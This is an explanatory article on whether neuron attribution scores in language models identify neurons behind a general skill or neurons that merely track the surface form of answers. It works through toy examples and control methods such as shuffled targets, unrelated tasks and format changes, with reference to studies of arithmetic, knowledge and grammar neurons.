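# Whether neuron attribution scores find the neurons behind a general skill or those that track its surface pattern

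## What a neuron attribution score measures

A neuron attribution score estimates how much one neuron in a language model contributes to one of the model's outputs. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, score every neuron in a model and examine the highest-scoring ones. They usually name these neurons after an ability, calling them, for example, knowledge neurons or arithmetic neurons. But the score usually measures only a neuron's effect on the probability of a few particular words, and a neuron can raise that probability without helping to compute the correct answer.

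### How a neuron reaches the next token

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each position separately. At every position, the model maintains a vector called the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this vector as a running sum that each block reads from and adds its output to.

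The MLP first expands the vector it reads into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), and then projects the list back down to the width of the stream. One entry in the longer list is a **neuron**, and the entry's value on a given input is the neuron's activation. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, write the output of the block as

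$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_i H_i \mathbf{V}_i, \qquad H_i = \sigma(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{K}_i)$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector the block reads, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and $\mathbf{K}_i$ and $\mathbf{V}_i$ are the neuron's key vector and value vector. The key vector determines which inputs switch the neuron on. The value vector is what the neuron writes, and training fixes it once and for all: an active neuron always adds the same direction to the stream, only more or less of it. (Many recent models multiply two such key products together to get the activation, which changes little here.) There are a lot of neurons. The models of two to four billion parameters that Li and Subramani (2026) studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have between 229,376 and 350,208 each.

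After the last layer, the model compares the stream with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a raw number called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. A neuron can therefore affect the next token directly, when its value vector lines up with the stored vectors of certain tokens. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) introduced the key-value reading of the MLP and conjectured that a key vector captures a pattern in the input and the matching value vector represents the distribution of tokens that follow that pattern. A neuron can also affect the next token indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. An attribution score combines the direct and indirect effects.

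### Three scores and their targets

A researcher first has to pick a **target**, the quantity, taken from the model's output, that the score is computed from. For a one-token answer, the target can be the probability of that token. For a longer answer, it can be the probability of the whole sequence or an average over the answer tokens. Another common target is the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong candidate answer.

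The cheapest score is activation times gradient. The gradient of the target with respect to a neuron is the rate at which the target changes as the neuron's activation changes slightly. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, multiply it by the activation $\bar a$ that the neuron actually has:

$$s = \bar a \cdot \frac{\partial P}{\partial a}\Big|_{a=\bar a}$$

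Their target $P$ is the probability of the whole output sequence. The formula looks arbitrary until one asks what would happen to $P$ if the neuron were silent. Write $P(u)$ for the probability when the activation is $u$ and everything else in the input stays the same. A first-order Taylor expansion around the actual activation gives

$$P(u) \approx P(\bar a) + (u-\bar a)\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial a}\Big|_{a=\bar a}$$

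and putting $u=0$ and rearranging gives

$$P(\bar a) - P(0) \approx \bar a \cdot \frac{\partial P}{\partial a}\Big|_{a=\bar a} = s.$$

The score is a linear estimate of how much the probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero. Measuring the drop directly takes a separate run of the model for each neuron, but one backward pass (the procedure that computes gradients) gives the estimate for all of them.

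Activation times gradient assumes that the output changes linearly with a neuron's activation, so it can badly underestimate the neuron's effect where the output has leveled off. Suppose a neuron with activation 4 adds exactly 4 to the gap between the right answer's logit and that of its only rival, and the gap would otherwise be zero. The right answer has probability 0.98 with the neuron and 0.50 without it, so the neuron's true effect is 0.48. But at 0.98 the probability has almost stopped rising, so the gradient is only about 0.018 and activation times gradient is 0.07. This problem is called gradient saturation, and *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) notes that it can give even an important feature a score of zero.

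Integrated gradients avoid the problem by adding up the gradient along the way. The method comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), where it scored the inputs of a network. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied it to neurons, with the probability of the single correct token as the target:

$$\text{Attr} = \bar a \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar a)}{\partial a}\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{\bar a}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial P\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\bar a\right)}{\partial a}$$

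The activation rises from zero to its actual value in $m$ steps (Dai and colleagues used 20), and the score sums the gradients at each step. For one neuron, with the rest held fixed, the integral that the score approximates is exactly $P(\bar a)-P(0)$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In the toy case above, 20 steps give 0.46, close to the true 0.48.

Attribution patching replaces the zero with a more informative point of comparison. It needs a **minimal pair**: two prompts that differ in one detail which changes the correct answer. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, pair "86 + 15" with "86 + 16", for example, and "The keys on the table", which calls for "are", with "The key on the table", which calls for "is". Their score for a neuron is

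$$s = (a^{\text{original}} - a^{\text{alternative}})\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}, \qquad L = \text{logit}(y) - \text{logit}(y')$$

where $y$ is the right answer to the original prompt and $y'$ the right answer to the alternative. A neuron scores high only if its activation differs between the two prompts and the choice between the two answers is sensitive to that activation. The method itself goes back to Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, who needed two forward passes and one backward pass to score every component of a model.

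Using the logit difference matters a good deal for telling skill from surface pattern. Nanda's example pairs the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with a version in which Mary does the giving. Any part of the model that only recognises that a name is due should favour both names equally, so its contribution to the difference cancels. It would not cancel if the target were simply the probability of "Mary", because whatever makes names in general more likely also makes "Mary" more likely. However, working out what kind of task the prompt poses is arguably part of the skill, and because both prompts pose the same task, comparing them cannot reveal the neurons that do this.

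Attribution patching is again a straight-line estimate, this time of what would happen if the neuron took its value from the other prompt, and it can be inaccurate. In a case study on a small model, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that the estimates correlated only weakly with the true effects of patching connections between components ($R^2 = 0.27$). Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimated and true effects for the five most important components in fourteen combinations of model and task. The average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects; on Llama-3.1-8B it was 20% for a task like Nanda's and 53% for recalling facts. They traced most of the error to nonlinear responses in the layers downstream, which a correction at the neuron itself cannot account for. Kramár, Lieberum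 and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, describe two ways the method can miss components that matter. Naganna and colleagues took a sensible precaution by using attribution patching to shortlist 2,000 neurons per layer, then measuring the exact effect of patching each one.

Integrated gradients measure a single neuron's effect on the target almost exactly. But if the target depends on both whether an answer is correct and whether it looks correct, a neuron can score highly for affecting either one, and a more accurate calculation won't show which.

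### From scores to sets of neurons

Scores come one prompt at a time, and someone has to decide where the list of important neurons ends. Dai and colleagues used a threshold: for each prompt they kept the neurons that scored above 0.2 times the highest score. Han and colleagues summed the scores over all examples of a task and took the top 0.1% of the neurons with positive scores, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. A consensus rule works from the sets found on single examples instead. If $C_i$ is the set of top neurons on example $i$, Li and Subramani define the task's set as

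$$S_P = \Big\{c : \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[c\in C_i] \ge P\Big\}$$

that is, every neuron that makes the top list on at least a share $P$ of the $n$ examples. Dai and colleagues added a rule of this kind on top of their threshold, with differently worded prompts for the same fact, and adjusted the required share until two to five neurons per fact remained on average. The size of a set of "skill neurons" is thus partly the researcher's choice. And while consensus weeds out accidents of individual prompts, it keeps whatever all the prompts have in common, which includes the look of their answers.

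To compare the sets $A$ and $B$ from two tasks or two datasets, researchers use the Jaccard index, the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index of two sets of neurons is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no neurons in common. It can be lower than the percentage of neurons they share. Two sets of 1,000 neurons that share 200, or 20% of each set, have an index of 0.11. Whether an index is high also depends on the size of the sets. Two random picks of 0.1% of a model's neurons would have an expected index of about 0.0005, and two random picks of 10% would have one of about 0.05.

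### Ablation

Overlap says nothing about whether the neurons matter to the model's answers. For that, researchers ablate them, which means overwriting their activations and measuring how much accuracy the model loses. There are three usual replacements:

- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to zero.
- **Mean ablation** sets it to the neuron's average over many prompts, which leaves the neuron's constant contribution in place and removes what varies with the input.
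- **Counterfactual ablation** sets it to the value the neuron takes on another input, normally the other half of a minimal pair. It removes only what distinguishes the two prompts, and it pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer.

Han and colleagues object to zero ablation because many neurons are never near zero in normal use, and setting them to an abnormal value can cause damage unrelated to their function. They relied on counterfactual ablation and got similar results with the other two methods. Li and Subramani used zero ablation and reached the same conclusions when they repeated their experiments with mean ablation.

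The task on which the researcher measures the loss does matter. Activation times gradient estimates the effect of zero ablation, and attribution patching estimates the effect of counterfactual ablation. If someone ablates the top neurons by either score and the model does worse on the same task, this mostly confirms that the estimate worked. Han and colleagues left same-task results out of their analysis because an effect there is trivial.

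### What would count as a skill

A **general skill** is a computation that gives correct answers across wordings, answer formats and datasets, including ones not used in the scoring. A **surface pattern** is a regularity in how answers look that a model can produce without the skill, such as the type of token, the letter of an option, a stock phrase or the language of the reply. A neuron that helps with addition and a neuron that helps to produce numerals will both score high on "86 + 16 =", but their scores should differ on prompts that require only one of the two.

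| What changes | Neuron behind a general skill | Neuron that tracks the surface pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The question's wording; answers look the same | Still scores high, and ablating it lowers accuracy | The same |
| The answer format, e.g. "one hundred and two" for "102" | Still matters | Drops out of the top scorers; ablation does little |
| The dataset, with the same skill required | Still matters | Matters only if the new answers happen to look like the old ones |
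| The skill required; answers look the same | Ablation does little | Still scores high, and ablation does damage |

Rewording the question, the variation in the first row, is the easiest to produce, but it doesn't distinguish skill neurons from pattern-trackers. The table also leaves out mixed cases. One neuron can serve both purposes, and a model might well have neurons that do real arithmetic but only for problems written in symbols. Those neurons would fail the test of generality even though they do more than track a surface pattern. Controls such as scoring with shuffled answers or ablating the neurons of an unrelated task are meant to help draw these distinctions.

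Naganna and colleagues ran a test of this sort on arithmetic in three Llama models. They posed the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, ranked the neurons separately for each format, and kept those that ranked high in all three. Mean-ablating these shared neurons quickly degraded the model's answers, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect. They then took calculations that Llama-3-8B got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% of those in multiplication, while copying random neurons repaired almost none.

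That is good evidence that the neurons do not depend on how the question looks. It is weaker evidence that they do not depend on the answer, because in all three formats the model had to produce a single number token in the final position. The two runs in a transfer also shared their operands and hence their answer, so neurons that only write out a result computed earlier would repair the failure just as well. The paper's own labels for what the shared addition neurons respond to in the symbolic format give this possibility some support. Labels that concern the result outnumber those that concern the operands by more than three to one.

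## How a score can follow the output, and the controls that test for it

In the made-up example below, a neuron that only raises the probability of digits in general gets a higher attribution score than the neuron that picks the right digit.

### A format neuron that outranks a skill neuron

Suppose a model reads "3+4=" and can continue with any of 102 tokens: "7", "8" and 100 tokens that are not digits. Only two neurons affect the logits, which would otherwise all be 0. Neuron F (for format) has an activation of 2 and adds 1 per unit of activation to the logits of both digits. Neuron S (for skill) has an activation of 1, and it adds 1 to the logit of "7" and subtracts 1 from the logit of "8". That puts "7" at 3, "8" at 1 and everything else at 0, so

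$$p(7) = \frac{e^3}{e^3+e+100} \approx 0.164, \qquad p(8) = \frac{e}{e^3+e+100} \approx 0.022$$

and the other 100 tokens share the remaining 81%.

Take the logarithm of $p(7)$ as the target and score both neurons by activation times gradient. If $w_v$ is the amount that one unit of a neuron's activation adds to the logit of token $v$, differentiating the softmax gives the score for a target $y$ as

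$$s(y) = a\Big(w_y - \sum_v p(v)\,w_v\Big)$$

A neuron scores well if it raises the target's logit more than it raises the probability-weighted average logit. F scores $2 \times (1 - 0.164 - 0.022) \approx 1.63$ and S scores $1 \times (1 - 0.164 + 0.022) \approx 0.86$. F, the format neuron, ranks first, even though without S the model would give "7" and "8" equal probability.

This is not an approximation error. Silencing F would really lower the log probability of "7" by 1.82, and silencing S would lower it by only 0.93. Most of the probability is on tokens that are not digits, and F is the neuron that moves it to the digits. (F's score is exactly 2 times the probability left on non-digits, so the confound is worst when the prompt leaves the form of the answer open.)

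Now compute the scores again with the wrong answer, "8", as the target.

| Neuron | Score for "7" | Score for "8" | True minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1.63 | 1.63 | 0 |
| S | 0.86 | −1.14 | 2 |

F helps the wrong answer exactly as much as the right one. For any neuron, the score for the right answer $y$ minus the score for the wrong answer $y'$ is $a(w_y - w_{y'})$, because the weighted average cancels. This is the score the neuron would get if the target were the logit difference.

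The signs matter here because someone who took absolute values first would conclude that S matters more for "8" (1.14) than for "7" (0.86), and might well discard it.

Using log probability as the target also matters. The gradient of a raw probability is the gradient of its logarithm multiplied by the probability itself, so scores shrink when the target is unlikely, and "8" is 7.4 times less likely than "7". On raw probability, F scores 0.266 for "7" and 0.036 for "8", while S scores 0.140 and −0.025. Subtracting leaves 0.230 for F and 0.166 for S, so the format neuron again scores higher. This is a practical problem because Dai and colleagues' knowledge-neuron score uses raw probability. One remedy is to divide each score by the probability of its target. Another is to compare ranks. Among thousands of idle neurons, F would come first for both digits, while S would drop from second place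 to last.

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, had to compare scores on problems that models nearly always solve with scores on those they mostly get wrong. They rescaled each problem's target to be 0 on one half of a minimal pair and 1 on the other.

### Neurons that only write out the answer

The example doesn't explain why S is active. Suppose that earlier layers have already computed the sum, and that a neuron W in one of the last layers responds to the result by adding 2 to the logit of "7". With an activation of 1, W has a true-minus-wrong score of 2, the same as S. Changing the wrong target won't show that W promotes the answer rather than computing the sum, because W raises the logit of the right digit relative to all the others. To show this, a researcher needs another task with the same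 answer, such as completing "The number of days in a week is", where W would also promote "7" although there is nothing to add.

Published sets of arithmetic neurons probably contain many neurons like W. Naganna and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the answer from the residual stream at each layer. In Llama-3-8B, the probes first got more than half of the answers right at layer 19, however the question was posed. The study took its neurons from layers 16 to 31, the last layer, so most of them are in layers where the probes can often predict the answer. The probes kept improving until layer 29, though, so the later layers may still do some of the arithmetic.

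Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, copied the outputs of single blocks in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, from one arithmetic question into another. They then measured how far the model's answer shifted. At the final token, the MLP blocks around layer 20 had a large effect when the two questions had different results. The effect fell sharply when the results were the same, as with 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. These blocks therefore carry the result rather than the operands, which is consistent with their neurons either calculating the result or only writing it out.

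In the other experiment, Stolfo and colleagues compared tasks by ranking single units (entries of an MLP's output vector rather than hidden neurons) by their effect and taking the top 400 for each task. Arithmetic in numerals and arithmetic in number words shared 50% of their top units. Arithmetic shared 22–23% with a task that only requires retrieving a number from the prompt, and 9–10% with factual questions. Chance alone would give 9.8%. So most of the overlap between the two kinds of arithmetic is not simply due to producing numbers. But the overlap with number retrieval is more than twice the chance level, and the units that contribute to it may rank highly because they help produce numbers rather than because they do arithmetic.

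The next table shows which controls would expose F and W. A neuron that does the addition should pass all of them.

| Control | Exposes F, which makes any digit likely | Exposes W, which writes out a settled "7" |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled targets of the same type | Yes | No |
| Unrelated task with the same answers | Yes | Yes |
| Unrelated task with different-looking answers | No | No |
| Random neurons, layer-matched or not | No | No |
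| Untrained network | No | No |
| Model that answers in digits but cannot add | Yes | Yes |
| Same skill, with answers in words | Yes | Yes, if W writes only the digit |

### Shuffled targets

The **shuffled-target control** extends the comparison of "7" with "8" to a whole dataset. The researcher keeps the prompts $x_1,\dots,x_n$, reassigns their answers by a random permutation $\pi$, and computes for each neuron

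$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[s(x_j, y_j) - s(x_j, y_{\pi(j)})\Big]$$

The same answers occur equally often before and after the shuffle, so a neuron that favours this type of answer in general has a $G$ near zero. The control therefore rules out neurons that would score highly however the questions and answers were paired. It does not show that a neuron computes anything exactly, because one that promotes all large numbers whenever the operands are large would also pass.

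The design has pitfalls. If several prompts share an answer, a shuffle will sometimes assign the right answer again. With two equally common option letters this happens half the time, which halves $G$. The wrong answers must also look like the right ones. In the example, if the wrong target were "Paris", one of the 100 tokens that neither neuron affects, the true-minus-wrong score would be 2 for F and 1 for S. (Shuffling the order of options in a multiple-choice question, as *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) does, is something else, since the target is still the right answer.)

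The idea of breaking the link between inputs and answers predates neuron scores for language models. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied it to image classifiers to test saliency maps, which are meant to mark the pixels that matter for a classification. For their data randomisation test, they permuted the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. If the maps look alike, they cannot explain how images relate to their labels. A companion test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones. Plain gradients passed both tests, but a popular method called Guided Backpropagation failed.

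Gradient times input (the pixel version of activation times gradient) and integrated gradients gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of the object after randomisation. In the weight test on a large image classifier, the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar, but the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The input dominates the product, and a neuron's activation could presumably dominate its score in the same way.

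Adebayo and colleagues retrained the network to test whether the method depends on what the network has learned, whereas the shuffled-target control leaves the network unchanged and tests whether a particular neuron's score depends on the right answer. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the result of the weight test depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation also passed on purpose-built tasks where only one of several objects determined the label, so failure on a single dataset is weak grounds for rejecting a method.

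Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, raised a related concern about probes. A probe that predicts parts of speech from a model's internal vectors may be using information already in those vectors, or it may have learned the task itself. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the tags. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random tags, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. The probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the linear probe's selectivity was 26.0 points, against 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer. The model's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second gave clearly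 higher selectivity.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind this control, that a model's vectors cannot contain the information needed for a random task. It reports a probing method that reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective method tested, although other experiments in the paper pointed the other way. The dispute about memorising doesn't apply to neuron scores, because computing them involves no training.

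Researchers still test probes with shuffled labels, and a recent refinement would also suit neuron scores. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying in an internal state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied still beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another (guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1). A similar control for neuron scores could shuffle two-digit answers only among two-digit answers.

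### The closest test on neurons

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have recomputed neuron scores with the answers shuffled between prompts. The closest is *Truth Neurons* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which compares right and wrong answers to the same prompt. Li, Cao and colleagues gave six models the questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, each with a true and a false answer labelled A and B in random order. They then took the difference between the integrated gradients for the probability of the right letter and those for the probability of the wrong letter. Their candidates, which include units in attention blocks as well as MLP neurons, had to stand out on at least 40% of the examples and have an average difference significantly above zero. They used one half of the data for selection and the other half for the significance test.

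This left between 35 and 655 neurons per model. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA in every model, by 1.4 to 18.8 percentage points, while zeroing the same number of random neurons changed it by less than one point. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing just 37 neurons lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 43.3%.

Subtracting the wrong answer's score from the right answer's is a better design than scoring the right answer alone, but it probably doesn't remove format neurons. Li and colleagues subtract raw probabilities and keep only questions that the model answers correctly, so the right letter starts out more likely than the wrong one. Suppose the right letter is three times as likely. A neuron that only makes option letters more probable might raise their combined share from 40% to 80%, which takes the right letter from 30% to 60% and the wrong one from 10% to 20%. The neuron then scores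 0.30 for the right letter and 0.10 for the wrong one, and the difference of 0.20 makes it look like a truth neuron.

A late neuron that writes out "A" whenever the model has chosen A would qualify as well, since A is correct in about half the examples and the threshold is 40%. The accuracies after ablation don't rule this out. Four of the six models end up within a percentage point of 50%, which is what guessing gives, and a model that had lost track of the options would do no better. Li and colleagues also report lower accuracy on TriviaQA and MMLU, but the models choose among listed options there too.

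### Unrelated tasks

An **unrelated-task control** compares a task's top neurons with those of a task that needs a different skill. A large overlap suggests that the shared neurons matter for nearly every task. Researchers can make the same comparison with ablation by measuring the **specificity gap**, which is the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own top neurons, minus the average accuracy it loses when they ablate other tasks' top neurons.

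*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) applied the knowledge-neuron score to the last layer of GPT-2 Small and found extreme overlap in the top-scoring neurons across 20 prompts. The prompts asked for unrelated facts, with answers such as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au", yet eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of them. Zeroing a prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average, with increases on 17 of the 20 prompts. Balogh's explanation is that these neurons push the model towards function words such as "the" and "in", so removing them makes the correct answer more likely.

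The increase in probability is odd, because a positive integrated-gradients score should mean that zeroing the neuron on its own lowers the probability. Either the ranking included large negative scores, or the effect of zeroing 20 neurons together is not the sum of their individual effects. The experiment also covers only one layer of a small, old model. Still, neurons that recur across unrelated facts are very unlikely to store any particular one.

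The choice of unrelated task determines what this control can detect. Factual questions with one-word answers would not expose a neuron that writes digits, because it would be inactive on them and so appear specific to arithmetic. Number retrieval, which Stolfo and colleagues used as a comparison, is a much stricter test because its answers are also numbers. Overlap between the neurons found for two tasks does not always mean the score is following the output, since the tasks can share a real sub-skill.

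### Random neurons

The **random-neuron control** ablates a random set of the same size to test whether any such set would do the same damage. This control is easy to pass because most neurons contribute little to any given prompt. The layer-matched version takes the same number of neurons from each layer, so it also tests whether the damage comes from disturbing sensitive layers. Format neurons pass both versions because ablating them has a much larger effect than ablating random neurons.

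*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) scored neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on millions of prompts, using the model's own top prediction as the target. A clustering algorithm then formed communities of neurons that often scored highly together. A community counts as explaining a prompt if, in at least one layer, removing it changes the prediction substantially and removing nearly everything else does not. In a comparison of scoring methods, communities explained 9.94% of 852,263 prompts. As a stricter baseline, the researchers shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, and the shuffled communities explained 2.91%.

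The shuffled communities have the same sizes and layers as the real ones, and each neuron appears equally often. The result therefore shows that the grouping of high-scoring neurons matters. But Shilov and colleagues shuffled sets of neurons, not targets, so the baseline can't show whether the scores track the skill or its surface pattern.

The paper's own findings show why that matters. A language model classed 42.3% of the communities as completing common phrases, 19.5% as suppressing particular tokens and only 3.7% as retrieval and computation, though the paper acknowledges that these labels may be inaccurate. The researchers closely examined one community of six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Ablating these neurons changes the model's predictions drastically, while ablating six random neurons has little effect. Yet choosing a word that fits "an" is clearly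 a surface pattern.

Shilov and colleagues also recomputed their scores with other targets. Coverage was 8.88% when the target was the word that actually came next in the text, and 8.74% when it was the margin between the model's two most likely tokens. Using the margin is much like subtracting a wrong target. But coverage measures how many prompts the communities explain, and two targets could reach similar coverage with different neurons.

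### Models that lack the skill

If a method finds "arithmetic neurons" in a model that cannot do arithmetic, its findings in a capable model mean little. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience experiment in which standard analyses of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper recommends repeating every analysis on a network with random weights and comparing the results. In its demonstration, a probe on an untrained language model predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The problem with neuron scores fits one of the errors the paper describes, "estimand/claim mismatch", in which researchers measure a different quantity from the one their claim is about.

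An untrained network is a weak control, however, because it lacks format neurons as well as the skill. It has not learned that a digit is due after "3+4=", so Neuron F would be missing from it and would look like a product of learning arithmetic. A better comparison is a model that answers in digits but gets them wrong, such as an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy from partway through training). Researchers can also compare checkpoints of the same model neuron by neuron, which they cannot do with separately trained models. Han and colleagues compared newer models with GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019.

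De Varda and colleagues made the comparison within one model, Llama-3.1-8B. They selected the top 1% of neurons by attribution score on arithmetic problems written in numerals, once using problems the model solved and once using problems it got wrong. They then tested whether the sum of these neurons' attribution scores on a problem written in words predicted whether the model would solve it. For neurons from solved problems, the correlation was 0.38 in English, 0.30 in Spanish and 0.38 in Italian. For neurons from failed problems, it was −0.05, 0.11 and 0.10. The model was answering arithmetic problems in both cases, so if the neurons only produced numbers, both sets should have predicted success about equally well. Some of the gap may be noise, because there were 1,600 solved problems and only 400 failed ones.

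### The same skill in another answer format

The most direct way to separate a skill from its surface pattern is to change the answer format while keeping the skill the same. De Varda and colleagues did this in 13 models by writing the same 2,000 problems in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Each prompt began with a worked example in the same format, so the model should answer in that format too. The top 1% of neurons for numerals had an average Jaccard index of 0.145 with those for English, 0.078 with those for Spanish and 0.069 with those for Italian. These are well above the 0.005 or so expected for random sets, but they mean that only about a quarter of the top neurons for numerals were also top neurons for English, and about one in seven or eight for Spanish and Italian.

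The rest may not all be format neurons, because a neuron that adds numbers would drop out of the Italian set if the model mostly failed to add in Italian. The models' median accuracy was 87.4% with numerals but 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

The results for single problems suggest that some of this happened. In most combinations of model and language, the numeral neurons were more engaged on problems the model solved than on those it got wrong. Patching their activations directly showed that answers that depended more on these neurons were also more likely to be correct, in 35 of 38 combinations. The relationship was much weaker for layer-matched random neurons.

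This control is more informative about the neurons that stay than about those that drop out. To interpret a neuron that drops out, a researcher must know that the model can handle the new format. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), which studies the effects of editing a model's activations when the same answers appear under different codes, checks this by asking the model which code stands for each answer, without giving it anything to judge. If the model fails this check, a researcher cannot attribute a change in its top neurons on the real task to the skill.

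## Knowledge neurons: a score for facts that also finds grammar

The best-known claim based on attribution scores comes from Dai and colleagues (2021), who said that a language model keeps each fact in a handful of "knowledge neurons". In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on a rule of English grammar and found neurons for that too. They concluded that such neurons hold patterns of words rather than knowledge. Their results support this conclusion well for grammar but less directly for facts.

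### The search for facts

Dai and colleagues studied BERT, a model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides. It has 12 layers, each with 3,072 MLP neurons. They used 27,738 facts covering 34 relations, such as a country and its capital, with about nine wordings per relation. They scored the neurons by integrated gradients and applied the threshold and consensus rule from the first section. They first required a neuron to pass the threshold in 70% of the wordings, then adjusted that share in steps of five percentage points to reach two to five neurons per fact.

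*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* uses different wordings of the same fact to filter out neurons that express "syntactic or lexical information", some of which the scores were expected to pick up. But a neuron that promotes "Dublin" in any context, or city names in general, would pass this filter too.

The search left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The same changes had almost no effect (−1.5% and −1.3%) when the neurons were chosen only for their high activation. Because the neurons were scored and tested on the same task, these results mostly confirm that the scores were accurate.

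The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two about different relations shared only 0.09, so the neurons are not all-purpose. But different relations usually call for different kinds of answers, such as cities, languages or occupations, so neurons that each promote one kind of answer would produce similar figures.

Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on sentences from the web. When a sentence mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, they hid the answer, and the fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485. When a sentence mentioned only Ireland, they hid a random word, and the average was 0.019. But the hidden word is the answer only in the first set of sentences, so a neuron that promotes city names would show the same difference.

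The individual examples are better evidence. The Dublin neurons were very active in a sentence about Dublin being the capital and barely active in one about it being an iconic destination, although the hidden word was "Dublin" both times. But "Dublin" is much easier to guess in the first sentence, and a neuron that only outputs a confident guess would be more active there too.

To change a fact, they subtracted the old answer's stored vector from the neurons' value vectors and added eight times the new answer's. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none for random neurons. This edit makes the neurons promote the new word directly, so it could work on any neurons that are active enough at the blank, whatever they did before. In another experiment, they tried to erase whole relations by zeroing the value vectors of 20 neurons. Perplexity, which measures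 how badly a model predicts the right word, rose by 37% to 141% on the erased relation and by 1% to 10% on the others. Here too, the edit may have damaged either the model's knowledge of the relation or its ability to produce a certain kind of answer.

### The same search for grammar

Niu and colleagues used BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Carl cures those horses" (grammatical) and "Carl cures that horses" (ungrammatical). They extracted 283 combinations of a noun with "this", "that", "these" or "those" and put each into 1,000 different sentences. They then used the same thresholds as Dai and colleagues to search for the neurons behind the determiner.

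Neuron 1094 in layer 9 (counting BERT's layers from 0 to 11) came up for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". Neuron 2096 in layer 10 came up for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that", though an appendix gives 88% and 81%. This neuron never came up for the plural determiners.

Niu and colleagues did not choose this singular neuron by its scores alone. According to the appendix, neuron 1835 in layer 11 came up even more often, for 92% of the combinations with "this" and 90% with "that". They excluded it because it also came up strongly for a few combinations with "these" and suppressing it did not have a clean effect on number. Another neuron came up for 85% of the combinations with "that" and almost no others, so it probably just promotes the word "that".

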